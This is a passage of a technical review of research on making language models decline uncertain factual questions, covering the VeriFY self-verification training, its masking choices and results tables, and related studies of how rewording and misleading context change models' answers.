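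The method is already in use outside the original experiments. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a set of Arabic AI systems whose development included the same kind of training.

### Nine kinds of probing question

Altinisik and colleagues tried nine ways of writing the probing question and illustrated them with a model that gives Toronto as the capital of Canada. The table paraphrases their examples and shows the results of training two Gemma 2 models on one kind of question at a time. The F1 score here combines the share of the trained model's answers that are right with the share of the original model's knowledge that the trained model still gives instead of declining to answer.

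| Kind of question | Example | F1, 2B model | F1, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Which Canadian city is the seat of the national government? | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Comparison | If Toronto is the capital because it is the largest city, is New York the US capital? | 80.3 | 90.6 |
| Exclusive alternatives | If Toronto were the capital, which city would host Parliament? | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Time and cause | When and why did Toronto become the capital? | 79.9 | 90.2 |
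| Reversal | Toronto is the capital of which country? | 79.5 | 89.9 |
| Category | Is Toronto a provincial capital, the federal capital or something else? | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| Implication | If Toronto were the capital, where would the federal offices be? | 79.1 | 90.2 |
| Source | Which official source would confirm that Toronto is the capital? | 78.7 | 90.0 |
| Justification | Why do you say that Toronto is the capital? | 78.3 | 90.3 |

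Rephrasing did best in both models, and it is the only kind whose example does not mention Toronto. Several of the others presuppose the mistake, and a model that tends to accept the premises in its input may make up a reason why Toronto became the capital. The differences are small, however, and the order differed between the models, with justification last in the small model and third in the large one.

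Altinisik and colleagues found that mixing more kinds helped, up to about four, and used four in their main experiments. For the 9B model, the main results were no better than the 91.2 from rephrasing alone.

### Why training skips the wrong answers

Fine-tuning normally makes every word of the training text more likely. A model trained on the full *Peanuts* example would therefore become more likely to name Eisenhower, the mistake the example is meant to catch.

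To prevent this, the researchers masked the wrong answers, meaning that those words stayed in the text but the model was not trained to produce them. *Minimal masking* excludes only the wrong answers from the training signal, so the model still learns to write the probing question, compare its answers and decline. *Span masking* excludes everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

Without masking, the 9B model declined more often and lost more of its right answers. Altinisik and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had reinforced falsehoods. That is plausible, because a model that has learned to make mistakes in its first answer will find more disagreements when it checks that answer. But greater caution would have the same effects, and the unmasked model also gave the fewest wrong answers. It scored 71.3% on the MMLU exam questions, against 71.6% with minimal masking,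 so any damage to its general knowledge was slight.

### Fewer wrong answers, few new right ones

The table shows Gemma 2 9B's results on TriviaQA. The refusal-trained model had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The sampling method gave the model's default answer only if at least half of several random samples agreed with it.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
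| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Agreement among samples | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

With minimal masking, wrong answers fall by 12.3 points, from 22.0 to 9.7, or about 44% of their earlier level. Right answers fall by 2.7 points. That is a good trade unless losing a right answer is more than about four and a half times as bad as giving a wrong one.

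The gain comes from declining, not from recalling more facts. On 4.8% of all questions, the trained model declined although the original model had answered correctly. If training had added no new right answers, the model would now be right on at most 72.2% of questions. It is right on 74.3%, so by this calculation, about 2 points are new. But the same calculation gives the sampling method 1.4 points, even though that method cannot produce new right answers, because it either gives the default answer or declines. Some of VeriFY's 2 points could therefore be due to chance variation in the answers or their grading.

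VeriFY clearly beat refusal training. Even the unmasked version gave more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. VeriFY's lead over the method based on agreement among samples was small for this model but much larger for some others, such as Qwen2.5 3B, where that method declined to answer most questions. Altinisik and colleagues observed that smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether two answers agreed.

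The experiment does not show that training works better than careful questioning. In Cohen and colleagues' older cross-examination study, ChatGPT got 77.2% of its TriviaQA claims right, close to Gemma's starting point. When it examined each claim three times and went with the majority, the reported rates imply that about 74% of all claims were right and accepted, and only about 4% were wrong and accepted. The two studies used different models, though, and Cohen and colleagues removed unclear claims by hand. VeriFY also needs far less computation per question after training.

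The trained behavior carried over to other questions, but with a greater loss of right answers. On Natural Questions, which the training did not include, minimal masking cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 43.2% to 24.3% and its right answers from 49.7% to 43.7%.

### The examples that training leaves out

Altinisik and colleagues did not train on every example they generated:

| First answer | Revised answer agrees | Revised answer disagrees |
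|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept, ends with the answer | Discarded |
| Wrong | Discarded | Kept, ends with "I don't know" |

They discarded the other examples to avoid teaching the model conflicting lessons. If a wrong answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, the example would have to teach the model either to state a falsehood or to decline to answer even though its answers agreed.

But these are the cases in which consistency is misleading. In the remaining training data, agreement always means the answer is right, and disagreement always means the first answer was wrong. Neither rule holds for new questions. A model that consistently gives Toronto as the capital will repeat it in the revised answer, find no conflict and state it confidently. Such mistakes probably make up much of the remaining 9.7%.

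It is also unclear how much the trained model relies on the comparison. In every training example, it could have made the right decision by detecting that its first answer was uncertain, which is roughly what refusal training teaches. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5 7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions. A general skill of comparing two answers should not depend so heavily on which model's answers were in the training data, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the model learned one. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that different model families represent uncertainty differently. Another possibility is that the training mostly teaches a model which of its own answers tend to be wrong.

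### Level accuracy, changing answers

Rewording can expose a mistake only if it sometimes changes the answer. The WikiProfile experiments in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* seem to suggest that it rarely does. They compare questions worded much like the Wikipedia text with more conversational ones, such as one referring to "the three guys from Friends Again". The researchers ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without reasoning on four pairs of question types. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant effect of phrasing.

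These tests compared overall success rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets 8 of those 60 wrong but 8 others right. Its accuracy is 60% both times, although 16 answers switched between right and wrong. Even a test that paired the two versions of each question would find no difference in accuracy, because the 8 losses cancel the 8 gains, so the changes can be detected only by counting them.

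Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made such a count for 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They set the models to give their most probable output, so random sampling could not explain a change. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of questions with the original wording, and on 38.4% when they took the most common result across all wordings of each question. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, the most common result differed from the result with the original wording.

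Some of these changes involve no right answer. The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that declines one wording and answers another wrongly also counts as having changed. For Qwen3 1.7B, the result changed on 21.8% of questions, but its accuracy was about 1% with either wording, so at most 1.7 of those 21.8 percentage points can involve a right answer. The count also misses cases where a model gives two different wrong answers, which a consistency check would catch. A few of the rewordings may have changed the question's meaning, since human annotators judged between 92% and 98% of them equivalent to the original.

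Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model knows the fact. This standard is too lenient for a model that guesses, because one that knows only that a birthday is in June gets another chance to guess the date with every rewording.

They also tested whether models could use this themselves by having them reword a question several times before answering. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. For GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. GPT-4o became more cautious and gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Rewording seems to help at least GPT-4.1 recall a few more facts, but far fewer than the number of changed answers might suggest.

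### When the prompt contradicts the memory

Phrasing has a much larger effect when the prompt contains a false statement. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and tested whether they favoured London or the capital they had learned in training. Qwen3 14B never favoured the learned capital when a plain question followed the false statement, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

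This does not contradict the WikiProfile result. WikiProfile measures whether a model can recall a fact when nothing in the prompt conflicts with it, while Fouilhé and colleagues measure which of two available answers a model gives. Most of the models could name the capitals without the false statement. Following the prompt is also not always a mistake, since the user may be supplying newer information than the model has.

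The result could still matter for VeriFY, because a trained model's wrong first answer is also a false statement in the text, and the wording of the probing question might affect whether the model repeats it. Altinisik and colleagues did not test this.

A consistent answer may not survive such pressure either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In further tests, answers held up better when the model also knew related facts, such as other details of a person's career. Under simulated peer pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts whose related facts the model knew best and by 28.8% for those whose related facts it knew least. Asking about related facts may therefore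 reveal more than repeating the original question. But Xu and colleagues scored the related answers against a list of correct ones, which a model checking itself from memory does not have.
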